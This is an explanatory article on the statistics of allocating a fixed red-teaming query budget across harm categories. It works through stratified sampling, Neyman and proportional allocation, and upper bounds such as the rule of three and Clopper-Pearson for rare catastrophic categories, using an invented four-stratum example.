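# Allocating a fixed red-teaming budget across risk categories

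## What is being estimated, and what does a query budget buy?

Red teaming tests an AI model by sending it requests that try to draw out harmful responses. A red team prepares these requests, or queries, and a grader (a person or another model) decides whether each response is harmful. The result is usually an attack success rate, the percentage of attempts that the grader judges successful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 used this measure.

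Queries and grading cost money, so a team has a limited budget, which it usually has to divide among several kinds of harm. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, tests chat models across 12 hazard categories and keeps 12,000 private prompts per language for its official test. An even division would give each category 1,000. MLCommons' results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, gives each system an overall grade and a grade for each hazard. Both kinds of grade rely on the same set of prompts, and a division that suits the overall grade can be a poor one for a particular hazard. Survey statisticians have worked on the same problem since the 1930s, dividing a fixed number of interviews among the different groups in a population.

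### A harm rate is an estimate

A percentage from a red-team run is an estimate from a sample, like a poll result. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models, treats any evaluation as an experiment whose score is a noisy estimate of some population quantity, and warns that a two-point gap between models is often within the noise on a benchmark of a few thousand items. In red teaming, the population is a body of requests far larger than any test, such as all the risky requests that users will send over a year. The harm rate, p, is the probability that a query drawn at random from that population produces a response graded harmful. The team cannot run the whole population, so it runs a sample of n queries and uses the harm rate in that sample, p̂, as its estimate of p.

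A team could instead care only about the prompts it ran. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. A claim about how a model will behave with users concerns generalized accuracy, so it carries extra uncertainty because the test questions are only one sample of those that could have been drawn.

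Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an observed harm rate depends on the attack method, scoring rule, threat model and sampling method as well as on the model, and that changing any of these changes the rate even if the model stays the same. So p always means the rate under one stated procedure.

To estimate p, we score each query 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not, then average the scores to get the share of harmful responses. *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934), a founding paper of modern survey sampling, uses the same scoring for any attribute that a person either has or lacks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) sets up model evaluations in the same way, using the mean score over the questions to estimate the expected score.

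If the true rate is 2 percent and the team sends 1,000 queries, it should see about 20 harmful responses, but one batch of 1,000 might produce 15 and the next 26. The standard error is the typical size of this variation in the estimate from one sample to another, and it indicates how far off the estimate is likely to be.

To calculate it, start with a single query. With probability p the score is 1, which is 1 − p above the average. With probability 1 − p the score is 0, which is p below the average. The variance is the average squared distance, p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², and this simplifies to p(1 − p). If the queries are independent, their variances add, so the sum of n scores has variance n·p(1 − p). Dividing the sum by n, to turn it into an average, divides the variance by n². What remains is

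Var(p̂) = p(1 − p) / n

and the standard error is its square root. With p at 2 percent and 1,000 queries it comes to 0.44 percentage points. When a sample contains a fair number of failures, the estimate falls within about two standard errors of the true rate 95 percent of the time, which here means between roughly 1.1 and 2.9 percent.

More queries reduce the standard error, but with diminishing returns. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries, so halving it takes four times as many, 4,000 instead of 1,000. More queries don't reduce an error that all of them share. When Wan and colleagues applied eight automated graders to the same responses, produced by two models under one attack, the measured success rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent, and a larger sample would not have resolved the disagreement. The formulas below assume that the grader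 is correct and the queries are independent.

### Strata and the weighted estimate

A single rate for all requests combines very different risks, such as insults and weapons. To separate them, the team divides the population into strata, one for each risk category, numbered h = 1 to H. The online textbook chapter *Stratified Sampling* states that strata must not overlap and must together make up the whole population. Risk categories can overlap. A request for a phishing message that also threatens its recipient could count as fraud or as abuse, so the team needs a rule that assigns it to one category.

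Each stratum h has a harm rate, p_h, and a target weight, W_h, which is its share of the population the estimate should describe. The weights, which are hard to determine, sum to 1. The overall harm rate is the weighted average of the stratum rates, the sum of W_h p_h over all strata.

Suppose a red team has 10,000 queries to divide among four strata. All the figures here are invented. A real team would not know the harm rates in advance, but fixing them lets us calculate exactly what each division of the queries would achieve.

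| Stratum | Target weight W_h | Harm rate p_h | Contribution W_h p_h | Expected queries in a random 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyday abusive content | 0.70 | 2% | 1.4% | 7,000 |
| B: fraud and cyber misuse | 0.25 | 1% | 0.25% | 2,500 |
| C: self-harm | 0.049 | 5% | 0.245% | 490 |
| D: mass-casualty weapons | 0.001 | 0.01% | 0.00001% | 10 |
| All | 1 | | about 1.895% | 10,000 |

The population here contains only requests in the four categories. Real traffic is mostly harmless. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on estimating rare failures, describes a deployed model's users as a large benign population with a small adversarial part. Covering all traffic would require a fifth stratum for ordinary requests, and the overall rate would be far lower.

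To estimate the overall rate from a stratified sample, the team sends n_h queries to stratum h, records the harm rate p̂_h that it finds there, and combines the results with the target weights:

p̂ = sum of W_h p̂_h

This estimate is correct on average over repeated samples for any values of n_h, provided every stratum gets at least one query. The weights correct for a stratum that receives more or less than its share of queries.

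The variance follows in two steps from the formula for a single rate. Inside stratum h, the estimate p̂_h has variance p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h. Multiplying an estimate by W_h multiplies its variance by W_h². The team draws each stratum's queries independently of the others, so luck in one has no bearing on luck in another, and the variances add:

Var(p̂) = sum of W_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

The formula multiplies each stratum's squared weight by the variance of a single query in that stratum, divides by the number of queries sent there, and adds up the results. Textbook versions include another factor, 1 − n_h/N_h, where N_h is the number of units in the stratum, for cases where the sample uses up a noticeable part of a finite pool. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, include it because they treat model evaluation as sampling from a fixed pool of examples on which each label costs money.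 When the supply of possible requests is practically unlimited, the factor is close to 1 and can be dropped.

Suppose the team divides its 10,000 queries in proportion to the weights, so that strata A, B, C and D get 7,000, 2,500, 490 and 10. The formula gives a standard error of 0.136 percentage points on a rate of 1.895 percent. A accounts for about 74 percent of the variance, and B and C for about 13 percent each. D contributes less than one hundred-thousandth of it, even with only ten queries, because the formula squares its tiny weight.

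### The variation that stratifying removes

If the team had drawn 10,000 queries at random from the whole population, without strata, the number in each category would also have varied by chance. C would have received 490 on average, but typically about 22 more or fewer. The model fails on 5 percent of the self-harm queries in C and about 1.9 percent of queries overall, so drawing too many from C would raise the estimate for reasons unrelated to the model. Fixing C's number at 490 removes this source of error.

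The algebra is short. A simple random sample has variance p(1 − p)/n, where p is the overall rate, and the numerator splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = sum of W_h p_h(1 − p_h) + sum of W_h (p_h − p)²

The first part is the variation within strata, and the second is the variation between them, meaning how far the stratum rates lie from the overall rate. Under proportional allocation, n_h equals nW_h. Substituting this into the stratified variance cancels one W_h in each term and leaves only the first part, divided by n. In lecture slides, Zhu (2023) identifies the between-strata term as the main reduction in variance and adds that stratifying works best when the strata have very different averages.

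The size of the saving varies. Junker (2012), in *Stratified Sampling Examples*, compares drawing 30 balls from three combined urns with drawing ten from each. When yellow balls make up 10, 50 and 90 percent of the three urns, drawing from each separately reduces the variance to about 62 percent of that from the combined draw. At 10, 20 and 30 percent, Junker finds that separate draws slightly increase the variance, but this comes from the small-sample divisor in his formula (n_h − 1 in place of n_h). With the formulas above, separate draws still reduce the variance by about 4 percent.

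As with the second set of urns, most of the variation in the red team's results lies within the strata, and here the share is even larger. The total variation per query is 0.018591, of which 0.018523 lies within strata and 0.000068 between them. The between-strata part is small because the harm rates are all a few percent or less, so the squared differences between them are tiny. Stratifying in proportion therefore adds little precision to the overall estimate, lowering its variance by less than half a percent, about as much as 37 additional queries would.

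The larger benefit is control over the sample sizes. The statistician Arthur Bowley's earlier theory considered only samples proportional to the size of each stratum. Neyman wrote, "I do not think that this restriction is necessary", and allowed samples of any size. The team therefore has to choose the sizes based on what it wants to know.

### Two goals for one budget

One goal is to estimate the overall harm rate accurately, which means minimizing the variance of the weighted estimate. A formula gives the allocation that does this, with more queries going to categories that have large weights and high variation. A team might use the overall rate to compare two versions of a model or to predict how many harmful responses users will receive.

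However, the overall rate counts every failure equally, and it barely depends on the failure rate in D. If the model complied with every request for help with a mass-casualty weapon, the true overall rate would rise from 1.895 to 1.995 percent, a change smaller than one standard error. The team could publish an accurate overall figure without knowing that this had happened.

The ten queries in D would reveal a failure as complete as that one, but they could easily miss a much rarer one. If D's true rate were 5 percent, 500 times the rate in the table, there would still be about a 60 percent chance that none of the ten queries produced a failure. When no failures are observed, p̂_h is zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that ten queries are enough to know the rate exactly.

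Rates this low still matter because people use these models at such a large scale. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur with some regularity after release. In the example, one request in ten million is a D request that gets a harmful answer, so a service that receives 100 million requests from this population would give about ten such answers.

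The other goal is therefore a tight upper bound on the harm rate of each rare and severe stratum. The upper bound is the highest rate compatible with the results at a stated confidence, here one-sided 95 percent. For ten clean queries it is about 26 percent, which gives no reassurance about weapons. Existing tests have the same weakness on a larger scale. Kaur examined eight evaluation suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts, and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

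Junker gives the example of a campus survey about sports facilities, in which student athletes are a small stratum and a proportional sample contains only a few of them. He advises working out how many athletes a separate estimate needs and raising their number accordingly, and says this will not spoil anything else. That is true if the extra interviews are added to the original sample, but under a fixed budget they must come from another stratum. If the red team moves 3,000 queries from A to D, the standard error of the overall rate grows from 0.136 to 0.170 percentage points, but a clean result in D would lower the upper bound on D's rate from 26 percent to about 0.1 percent, still ten times the true rate.

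## Which allocation gives the most accurate overall harm rate?

Neyman allocation gives the most accurate estimate of the overall harm rate. It assigns queries to each stratum in proportion to the stratum's target weight multiplied by its standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within the stratum. In the example with 10,000 queries, Neyman allocation has a standard error of 0.134 percentage points, compared with 0.136 for the proportional division and 0.203 for an equal division of 2,500 queries per stratum.

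The name refers to Neyman's 1934 paper, but *Direct Proof of Exact Sample Allocation Optimality with Cost Constraints* (Wright, 2019) also credits a 1923 paper by A. A. Tschuprow. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) describe the dispute over who deserves credit for the basic results of sampling theory and argue that Neyman's paper was pivotal in turning the mathematics into plans for real surveys.

### Deriving the formula

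Writing σ_h for the standard deviation in stratum h, √(p_h(1 − p_h)), shortens the variance of the overall estimate to

Var(p̂) = sum of W_h² σ_h² / n_h

and the task is to make it as small as possible while the n_h add up to n. An extra query in any stratum lowers the variance, but by less than the query before it. At the best division, one more query must lower the variance by the same amount in every stratum. Otherwise the team could gain by moving a query from a stratum where it helps less to one where it helps more.

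The Lagrange multiplier, λ, is a standard calculus device for minimizing something under a constraint. Here it equals that common amount. We add λ times the constraint to the variance:

L = sum of W_h² σ_h² / n_h + λ(sum of n_h − n)

Setting the derivative with respect to each n_h to zero gives

−W_h² σ_h² / n_h² + λ = 0, so n_h = W_h σ_h / √λ

The n_h must add up to n, so √λ is the sum of W_h σ_h divided by n. Substituting this value gives Neyman allocation:

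n_h = n × W_h σ_h / (sum of W_h σ_h over all strata)

These sample sizes minimize the variance because each 1/n_h is a convex function of n_h. The minimum variance is (sum of W_h σ_h)² / n.

Neyman found the same answer without calculus. He rearranged the variance so that only one term depended on how the sample was divided. That term is a sum of squares, so its minimum is zero, which it reaches when each stratum's sample size is proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation.

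The same rearrangement gives the cost of missing the optimum. Write n_h* for the Neyman number and n_h for the number the team actually uses. When the supply of requests is practically unlimited, the variance exceeds its minimum by the fraction

(1/n) × sum of (n_h − n_h*)² / n_h

Because the misses are squared, small ones raise the variance very little. If the team in the example gave C 600 queries instead of 800 and sent the other 200 to A, the variance would rise by only 0.7 percent. Because of the division by n_h, sending a stratum too few queries raises the variance more than sending it too many.

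### Neyman, proportional and equal allocation in the example

| Stratum | W_h | σ_h | W_h σ_h | Neyman | Proportional | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyday abusive content | 0.70 | 0.140 | 0.09800 | 7,337 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| B: fraud and cyber misuse | 0.25 | 0.099 | 0.02487 | 1,862 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| C: self-harm | 0.049 | 0.218 | 0.01068 | 800 | 490 | 2,500 |
| D: mass-casualty weapons | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.00001 | 1 | 10 | 2,500 |
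| Standard error (percentage points) | | | | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.203 |

Compared with proportional allocation, Neyman allocation moves queries from B, where the model rarely fails, to C, where it fails most often. This reduces the variance by 3.7 percent. The team would need about 10,380 queries to get the same precision from proportional allocation.

Equal allocation would need about 23,200 queries. It gives A only a quarter of them, although A has 70 percent of the weight, and A then accounts for 93 percent of the variance.

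The gain over proportional allocation is small because the standard deviations that matter are similar. In lecture slides, Zuev (2013), in *Neyman Allocation vs Proportional Allocation*, gives the difference between the two variances as

(1/n) × sum of W_h (σ_h − σ̄)²

where σ̄ is the weighted average of the standard deviations. If all the strata have the same standard deviation, the difference is zero and the two allocations coincide. In the example σ̄ is 0.134, and A, with most of the weight, is very close to it at 0.140. C and D are further away, but they have little weight.

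Yes-or-no scores also limit how far apart the standard deviations can be. At low harm rates, σ_h is roughly the square root of p_h, so although C's harm rate is five times B's, its standard deviation is only 2.2 times as large. Between harm rates of 20 and 80 percent, σ_h stays between 0.4 and 0.5.

Neyman allocation's advantage over proportional allocation grows when a stratum with a substantial weight has a very different standard deviation from the rest. If a new jailbreak made the model fail on 50 percent of the queries in C, C's standard deviation would rise to 0.5 and Neyman allocation would assign C 1,662 queries. The variance would then be 24 percent lower than under proportional allocation.

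Quantities without an upper limit can differ much more. In the standard textbook *Sampling Techniques*, Cochran (1977) estimates the total population of 64 large US cities in 1930 from a sample of 24. The 16 largest cities are one stratum and the other 48 are another, and the variance among the largest is nearly ten times as great. The standard error is about 2.4 million people for a simple random sample and 1.4 million for a proportional one. It falls to 1.0 million with 12 cities from each stratum. Equal allocation is the most accurate of the three here because it happens to match Neyman allocation almost exactly. The second stratum has three times as many cities, but its standard deviation is about a third as large.

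### Unequal costs, finite pools and whole numbers

Some queries cost more than others, for example because an expert has to grade the responses. If a query in stratum h costs c_h, the constraint becomes a limit on total spending, the sum of c_h n_h. The derivative condition is then −W_h² σ_h² / n_h² + λc_h = 0, and the solution is

n_h in proportion to W_h σ_h / √c_h

Cochran proves that the same proportions also give the cheapest sample that reaches a chosen variance.

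Suppose the budget would pay for 10,000 ordinary queries, but clinicians must grade the self-harm responses, so a query in C costs four times as much as any other. C's allocation falls from 800 queries to about 370, but its share of the spending rises from 8 to about 15 percent, because the square root reduces the number of queries by a smaller factor than the price increase.

If the team wants the harm rate for a fixed pool of prompts, the finite-pool factor 1 − n_h/N_h returns to each stratum's variance. As Morikawa and colleagues show, multiplying this out splits the variance into two sums:

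sum of W_h² S_h² / n_h − sum of W_h² S_h² / N_h

Here S_h is the standard deviation of the scores in the pool, calculated with the divisor N_h − 1. The second sum doesn't contain n_h, so it lowers the variance by the same amount under every allocation and doesn't change the best proportions.

With a finite pool, the formula may call for more prompts than a stratum has, as Wright (2017) points out in *Exact optimal sample allocation*. If the pool held only 500 self-harm prompts, the team would run all of them and use the formula to divide the remaining 9,500 queries among the other strata, with 7,576 going to A, 1,923 to B and 1 to D.

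The formula also rarely produces whole numbers, and Wright notes that rounding does not guarantee the smallest variance. An exact method starts with one query in each stratum and adds the others one at a time. Each new query goes to the stratum with the largest value of

W_h² σ_h² / [n_h(n_h + 1)]

This is how much the variance would fall if the stratum went from n_h queries to n_h + 1, since 1/n_h − 1/(n_h + 1) equals 1/[n_h(n_h + 1)]. Morikawa and colleagues prove that giving each query to the stratum with the largest reduction is optimal at every budget. Within a stratum, each reduction is smaller than the one before, so taking the largest available reduction at every step selects the largest ones overall, and no other division of the same number of queries reduces the variance more.

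In the example, A receives five more queries before B gets its second, and A has 13 by the time C gets its second. After 10,000 queries, the allocation is 7,337, 1,862, 800 and 1, the same as rounding gives. *A Simple Method of Exact Optimal Sample Allocation under Stratification* (Wright, 2014) links exact allocation to the method that distributes seats in the US House of Representatives among the states.

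When costs differ, the team divides each value by c_h and stops when the next query would exceed the budget, which can leave money unspent. Wright's 2019 report works through a case with three strata, unit costs of $4, $1 and $9, and a budget of $55. The formula gives 4.36, 3.91 and 3.74 units. Rounding each to four would cost $56. The step-by-step method stops at 4, 4 and 3 units after spending $47, and no allocation costing $47 or less has a smaller variance. But 4, 3 and 4 units cost exactly $55 and have a variance about 15 percent lower. With thousands of queries, the unspent amount is too small to matter.

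### Experiments with approximate Neyman allocation

Neyman allocation depends on standard deviations that the team doesn't know before testing. One approach is to guess them from a cheaper model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, using tests where each answer needs a costly label, such as an expert's judgment of whether it is correct. Active testing means choosing which answers to label so that a few labels give a good estimate of the score on the whole test.

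A small model, the surrogate, answers every question ten times. The method groups the answers by meaning and calculates their semantic entropy, which is zero when all ten agree and rises as they spread over more meanings. It puts questions with zero entropy in one stratum and divides the rest by entropy into four strata of equal size.

To guess the standard deviation in a stratum, the method takes the share of each question's ten answers that fall in the largest group and averages it over the stratum's questions to get p_h. It then sets the number of labels in proportion to the stratum's size times (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75). The added 0.75 prevents a stratum from losing nearly all its labels because the surrogate's answers to each question all fall in one group. The correction is strong. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so the sum lies between 0.75 and 1.25, and no stratum is sampled at more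 than 1.67 times the rate of another. The result is a compromise between Neyman and proportional allocation.

The experiments used two benchmarks on academic subjects (MMLU-Redux and MMLU-Pro), one on graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and one on image understanding (MMBench). With 70 labels, the method's mean squared error was up to 28 percent lower than that of simple random sampling. It matched random sampling's error with 15 to 28 percent fewer labels, or 22.9 percent fewer on average. On MMLU-Redux, 144 labels gave the same error as 200 randomly sampled ones.

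Part of this gain comes from stratifying and part from the allocation. Liu and colleagues separated the two effects on MMLU-Redux by keeping the same strata and changing only the allocation rule. The table shows the average over five budgets, from 50 to 800 labels.

| Allocation rule | Labels in each stratum | Mean squared error (random sampling = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | The same number | 90.9 |
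| Proportional | In proportion to size | 91.4 |
| Square root | In proportion to the square root of size | 86.3 |
| Approximate Neyman | In proportion to size times the guess plus 0.75 | 83.7 |
| True Neyman | In proportion to size times the true standard deviation | 82.8 |

Proportional allocation over the strata removes almost 9 percent of the error. Switching to approximate Neyman allocation removes about 8 percent of the remaining error, so the headline figure of 28 percent overstates the allocation rule's contribution. The small differences in the table are also uncertain. At 100 labels, the approximate method had a lower error than true Neyman allocation, 80.7 against 85.7. True Neyman allocation has the smallest possible variance, so apart from rounding, only chance variation between simulation runs can explain this result.

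All four benchmarks measure capability, not harm, and a program can check their answers. The method relies on a larger model's results varying on the same questions that a small model answers inconsistently. The experiments don't show whether a small model's inconsistency would also predict where a larger model gives harmful answers. Liu and colleagues also describe open-ended responses, which red teams usually grade, as an unsolved problem for active testing.

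### The case for proportional allocation

Proportional allocation needs only the target weights. Neyman recommended it for the general case, because "a wrong adjustment" of the sample sizes can produce a larger variance than proportional sampling. He had in mind surveys that measure many unrelated characteristics, or whose purpose is still undecided when the sample is drawn. Zuev similarly notes that when a survey measures several things, usually no single allocation is optimal for all of them. A red team has this problem when it runs the same queries on two models that fail in different categories.

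In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how much a wrong adjustment can worsen an estimate. For each of 19 question-answering systems, they used 250 human labels to estimate how often the cited evidence supported the system's 1,000 answers. An automatic judge had scored every answer, and they used these scores to divide the answers into ten strata and guess each stratum's standard deviation.

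Compared with proportional allocation over the same strata, using the guesses reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems and increased it for six, with changes ranging from a 49.5 percent reduction to a 71.7 percent increase. In the worst case, the judge rated the answers in the top stratum as almost certainly supported, so the rule cut that stratum's labels from 25 to five. Only 77 percent of those answers were supported, and the results in that stratum varied a great deal.

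Overconfidence was a general problem. When Liu, Zou and colleagues made the judge's probabilities more extreme before calculating the allocation, the error rose in 26 of 27 configurations, and when they made them less extreme, it fell in 20. They recommend starting with proportional allocation within score strata. A red team would make the equivalent mistake if it assumed a category was safe because an earlier model refused everything in it, and then tested it with too few queries to find out otherwise.

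Proportional allocation is also optimal in a different sense. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability of a large error without any assumption about the failure rates. For a stratified estimate it says that the probability of an error of ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2ε² / sum of (W_h² / n_h))

The bound is tightest when the sum of W_h²/n_h is smallest. This is the earlier minimization without σ_h, so the Lagrange multiplier gives n_h proportional to W_h. This would be the best allocation if every stratum had the largest possible standard deviation, 0.5.

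The guarantee holds whatever the rates are, but it is loose. With 10,000 queries divided proportionally, the estimate has at least a 95 percent chance of being within 1.36 percentage points of the true rate. That margin is too wide to be much use for a harm rate of 1.9 percent, and two standard errors are only 0.27 points. The better reason to choose proportional allocation is that it avoids the risk of bad guesses and, in cases like the example, gives up very little precision.

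Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, stratified by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations. Equal allocation was less accurate because the strata differed greatly in size, as they do in the red team's example. It did about as well as proportional allocation on MMLU-Redux, where four of the five strata were the same size.

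Red teams have also used proportional allocation. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao, 2025) tested four models with prompts from SALAD-Bench, a collection of 21,000 harmful questions. For each type of attack, the study divided 200 prompts among six harm categories in proportion to each category's share of the collection. The weights therefore reflect the collection, which may differ from what users ask. The study also compares harm rates between categories, but the samples are small for that purpose. With an average of 33 prompts per category, one more successful attack raises a category's rate by about three percentage points.

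### Why the rarest category gets one query

Proportional allocation gives D ten queries, and Neyman allocation cuts this to one. Under the exact whole-number method, D would not get a second query until the total budget reached about 18,900. A single harmless response to a weapons request is compatible with any harm rate in D up to 95 percent, so the test would provide almost no information about that category.

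Giving D a single query is still the right decision for the overall rate. With that one query, D contributes about 0.006 percent of the variance. Moving 1,000 queries from A to D would remove nearly all of D's contribution, but it would increase A's by about 2,000 times as much.

D gets few queries because of its small weight, 0.001, as well as its low harm rate. Even if the model failed on half of D's queries, which would give D the highest possible standard deviation, Neyman allocation would still give it only 37 queries. The overall rate counts every failure equally, so a team that considers a weapons answer worse than an insult has to change the goal, by weighting failures by severity or reserving a minimum number of queries for D.

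## How many queries does a rare catastrophic category need?

To show with 95 percent confidence that D's harm rate is below 1 in 1,000, the team has to send 2,995 weapons queries and get no harmful response to any of them. That is 30 percent of the budget for a stratum with 0.1 percent of the weight. A tighter bound requires proportionally more queries. D's true rate is 1 in 10,000, and a bound at that level would take 29,956 queries with no harmful responses, three times the whole budget.

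### From a clean run to an upper bound

If the harm rate is p, a single query gets a harmless response with probability 1 − p, and n independent queries all get one with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Solving for n instead gives the number of queries for a chosen bound:

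n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 this is 2.9957 / 0.0010005, or 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995.

The 95 percent means that if D's rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, at most 5 percent of such runs would come back clean. It isn't the probability that D's rate is below 1 in 1,000, which also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the equation becomes np ≈ 3. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) uses this step to derive the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of about 3/n after n clean trials. Kaur credits the rule to a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* By this rule, a treatment that has caused no complications in 100 patients could still have a complication rate of 3 percent. The rule's bound is somewhat too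 high for very small samples. For ten clean queries, it gives 30 percent, while the exact bound is 26 percent.

The rule of three covers only clean runs. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, applies the same reasoning to any number of failures. If the team observes k failures, the upper bound is the rate at which it would have had only a 5 percent chance of seeing k or fewer:

sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

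Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n queries fail. When k is zero, only the term (1 − p)^n remains. At low failure rates, the bound is about 3.00/n with no failures, 4.74/n with one, 6.30/n with two and 7.75/n with three. One failure among 2,995 queries would therefore raise D's bound from 0.10 to 0.16 percent.

Many statistics programs report a two-sided 95 percent interval, which leaves 2.5 percent on each side. After n queries with no failures, the interval's upper end is about 3.7/n, and lowering it to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,688 queries. A team comparing its bound with someone else's should check whether each is one-sided or two-sided.

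The usual interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate fails badly for rare events. McGrath and Burke (2023), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculate that with 600 trials and a true rate of 1 in 10,000, it contains the true rate only 5.8 percent of the time. This is the chance of seeing at least one event, because with no events the interval shrinks to the single point zero. The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this problem but is often wider than it needs to be, which is better for a safety claim than being too narrow.

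Measuring D's rate would take far more queries than bounding it. For a rate of 1 in 10,000 and a margin of error of plus or minus 40 percent of that rate, McGrath and Burke give a sample size of about 340,000 with the Clopper-Pearson interval, or 240,000 with the more familiar Wald interval.

### Leaving room for a failure

A model whose rate is too high can still have a clean run by luck, which Kaur calls false certification. The table gives the chance of a clean run at two true rates. If the highest acceptable rate is just under 1 in 1,000, the third column is the chance of false certification, and the last is the chance that a good model passes.

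| Queries in D | Upper bound if all are clean | Chance of a clean run at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a clean run at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% | 95% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% | 81% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 5% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | below 0.01% | 37% |

A plan that relies on 2,995 clean queries can easily fail even when the category meets its target. D's true rate is a tenth of the target, but its run has only a 74 percent chance of being clean. Otherwise, the team sees a failure and cannot make its claim. In general, if the true rate is a fraction f of the target, the chance of a clean run is about 0.05^f. For a 95 percent chance of a clean run, the true rate would have to be about 58 times lower than the target.

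The team can make the plan sturdier by allowing for failures in advance.

| Failures allowed | Queries for a bound of 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 97% |

All three plans have a 5 percent chance of passing a model whose true failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Allowing one failure requires about 1,750 more queries and cuts the chance of a wasted test from 26 to 8 percent. Allowing a second requires another 1,550 queries and reduces that chance by a smaller amount.

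The team has to choose the plan before it sees any results. Suppose it plans for zero failures, sees one, and then extends the run to 4,740 queries, passing the model if no more failures occur. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 5.0 percent chance of passing on a clean first run and a further 2.6 percent chance of passing through the extension. The team would report its bound at 95 percent confidence, but the actual confidence would be a little over 92 percent.

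### Bounds that must all hold at once

Each 95 percent bound has up to a 5 percent chance of being too low. If the team publishes one for each of its four strata, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 18.5 percent. With 12 strata, as in MLCommons' test, it can reach 46 percent.

The Bonferroni correction restores joint confidence by dividing the 5 percent among the bounds. With four strata, each bound gets 1.25 percent, and the number of clean queries needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 rises from 2,995 to ln 0.0125 / ln 0.999, or 4,380. With 12 strata it is 5,478. Each doubling of the number of strata adds only about 693 queries, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of that number. But every stratum that needs such a bound must have that many queries of its own, so 12 would need 65,736 in total, more than five times the 12,000 prompts in MLCommons' test.

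The correction covers the worst case for how errors in different strata coincide. Because the team samples the strata independently, it could use an exact calculation instead, but this would save only 19 of the 4,380 queries. Dividing the 5 percent unevenly saves more. If D gets 4 percent and the other three strata share the remaining 1 percent, D needs 3,218 clean queries. The bounds for A, B and C widen a little, which matters less because the team has no catastrophic claim to support there.

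The team needs no correction if it decided beforehand to rely only on D's bound. It does need one if it looks at all the results and then reports bounds for whichever strata came back clean. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, warn that correcting only for the number of clean strata gives less confidence than stated, because those strata were selected using the data.

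Colombi and colleagues study a problem that is mathematically the same as a red team's under equal allocation. Each of M categories gets n independent trials, and the aim is to bound the highest rate among the K categories where the event never occurred. The Bonferroni bound is ln(M/0.05)/n. They prove that no method valid for every possible set of rates can in general do better than about ln(K/0.05)/n. A better method can therefore lower the bound by at most about ln(M/K)/n.

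They also construct a method that achieves some of this saving by replacing M with an effective number of categories, the sum of (1 − p̂_h)^b with b equal to ln n, plus an allowance for sampling error. A category with frequent failures counts for much less than one, but red-team categories rarely have enough failures for this to help. With 2,500 queries in each stratum and typical results, the four strata in the example count as about 3.4, but the allowance raises the total to 4.3, more than the actual four, so the plain correction does slightly better.

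Painsky addresses a different case, in which nobody has listed every possible outcome in advance. In 2006, New Zealand recorded 58 new cancer cases among Maori women and girls under 30. The health ministry's report distinguished 75 types of cancer, 38 of which did not occur in this group. Using 75 types, the Bonferroni bound on the share of any unseen type is 12.6 percent, but this bound requires knowing the number of types, and there are many more than 75. Painsky's bound doesn't depend on that number, and for 58 cases it is about 8.9 percent.

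A red team could use it for kinds of harmful response that it had not thought to define. After 10,000 queries drawn at random from the whole population, any single kind that never appeared has a rate below about 0.1 percent. That bound is about three times as high as the 0.03 percent bound for a kind specified in advance. D's entire share of the population is also 0.1 percent, so this bound would not help with weapons.

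### How far a clean result should change the odds

An upper bound rules out high rates, but someone deciding whether to release a model also wants to know how much a clean result should change their mind. Kaur answers this by comparing two hypotheses, an unacceptable harm rate p_u and an acceptable one p_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability at the unacceptable rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

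Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

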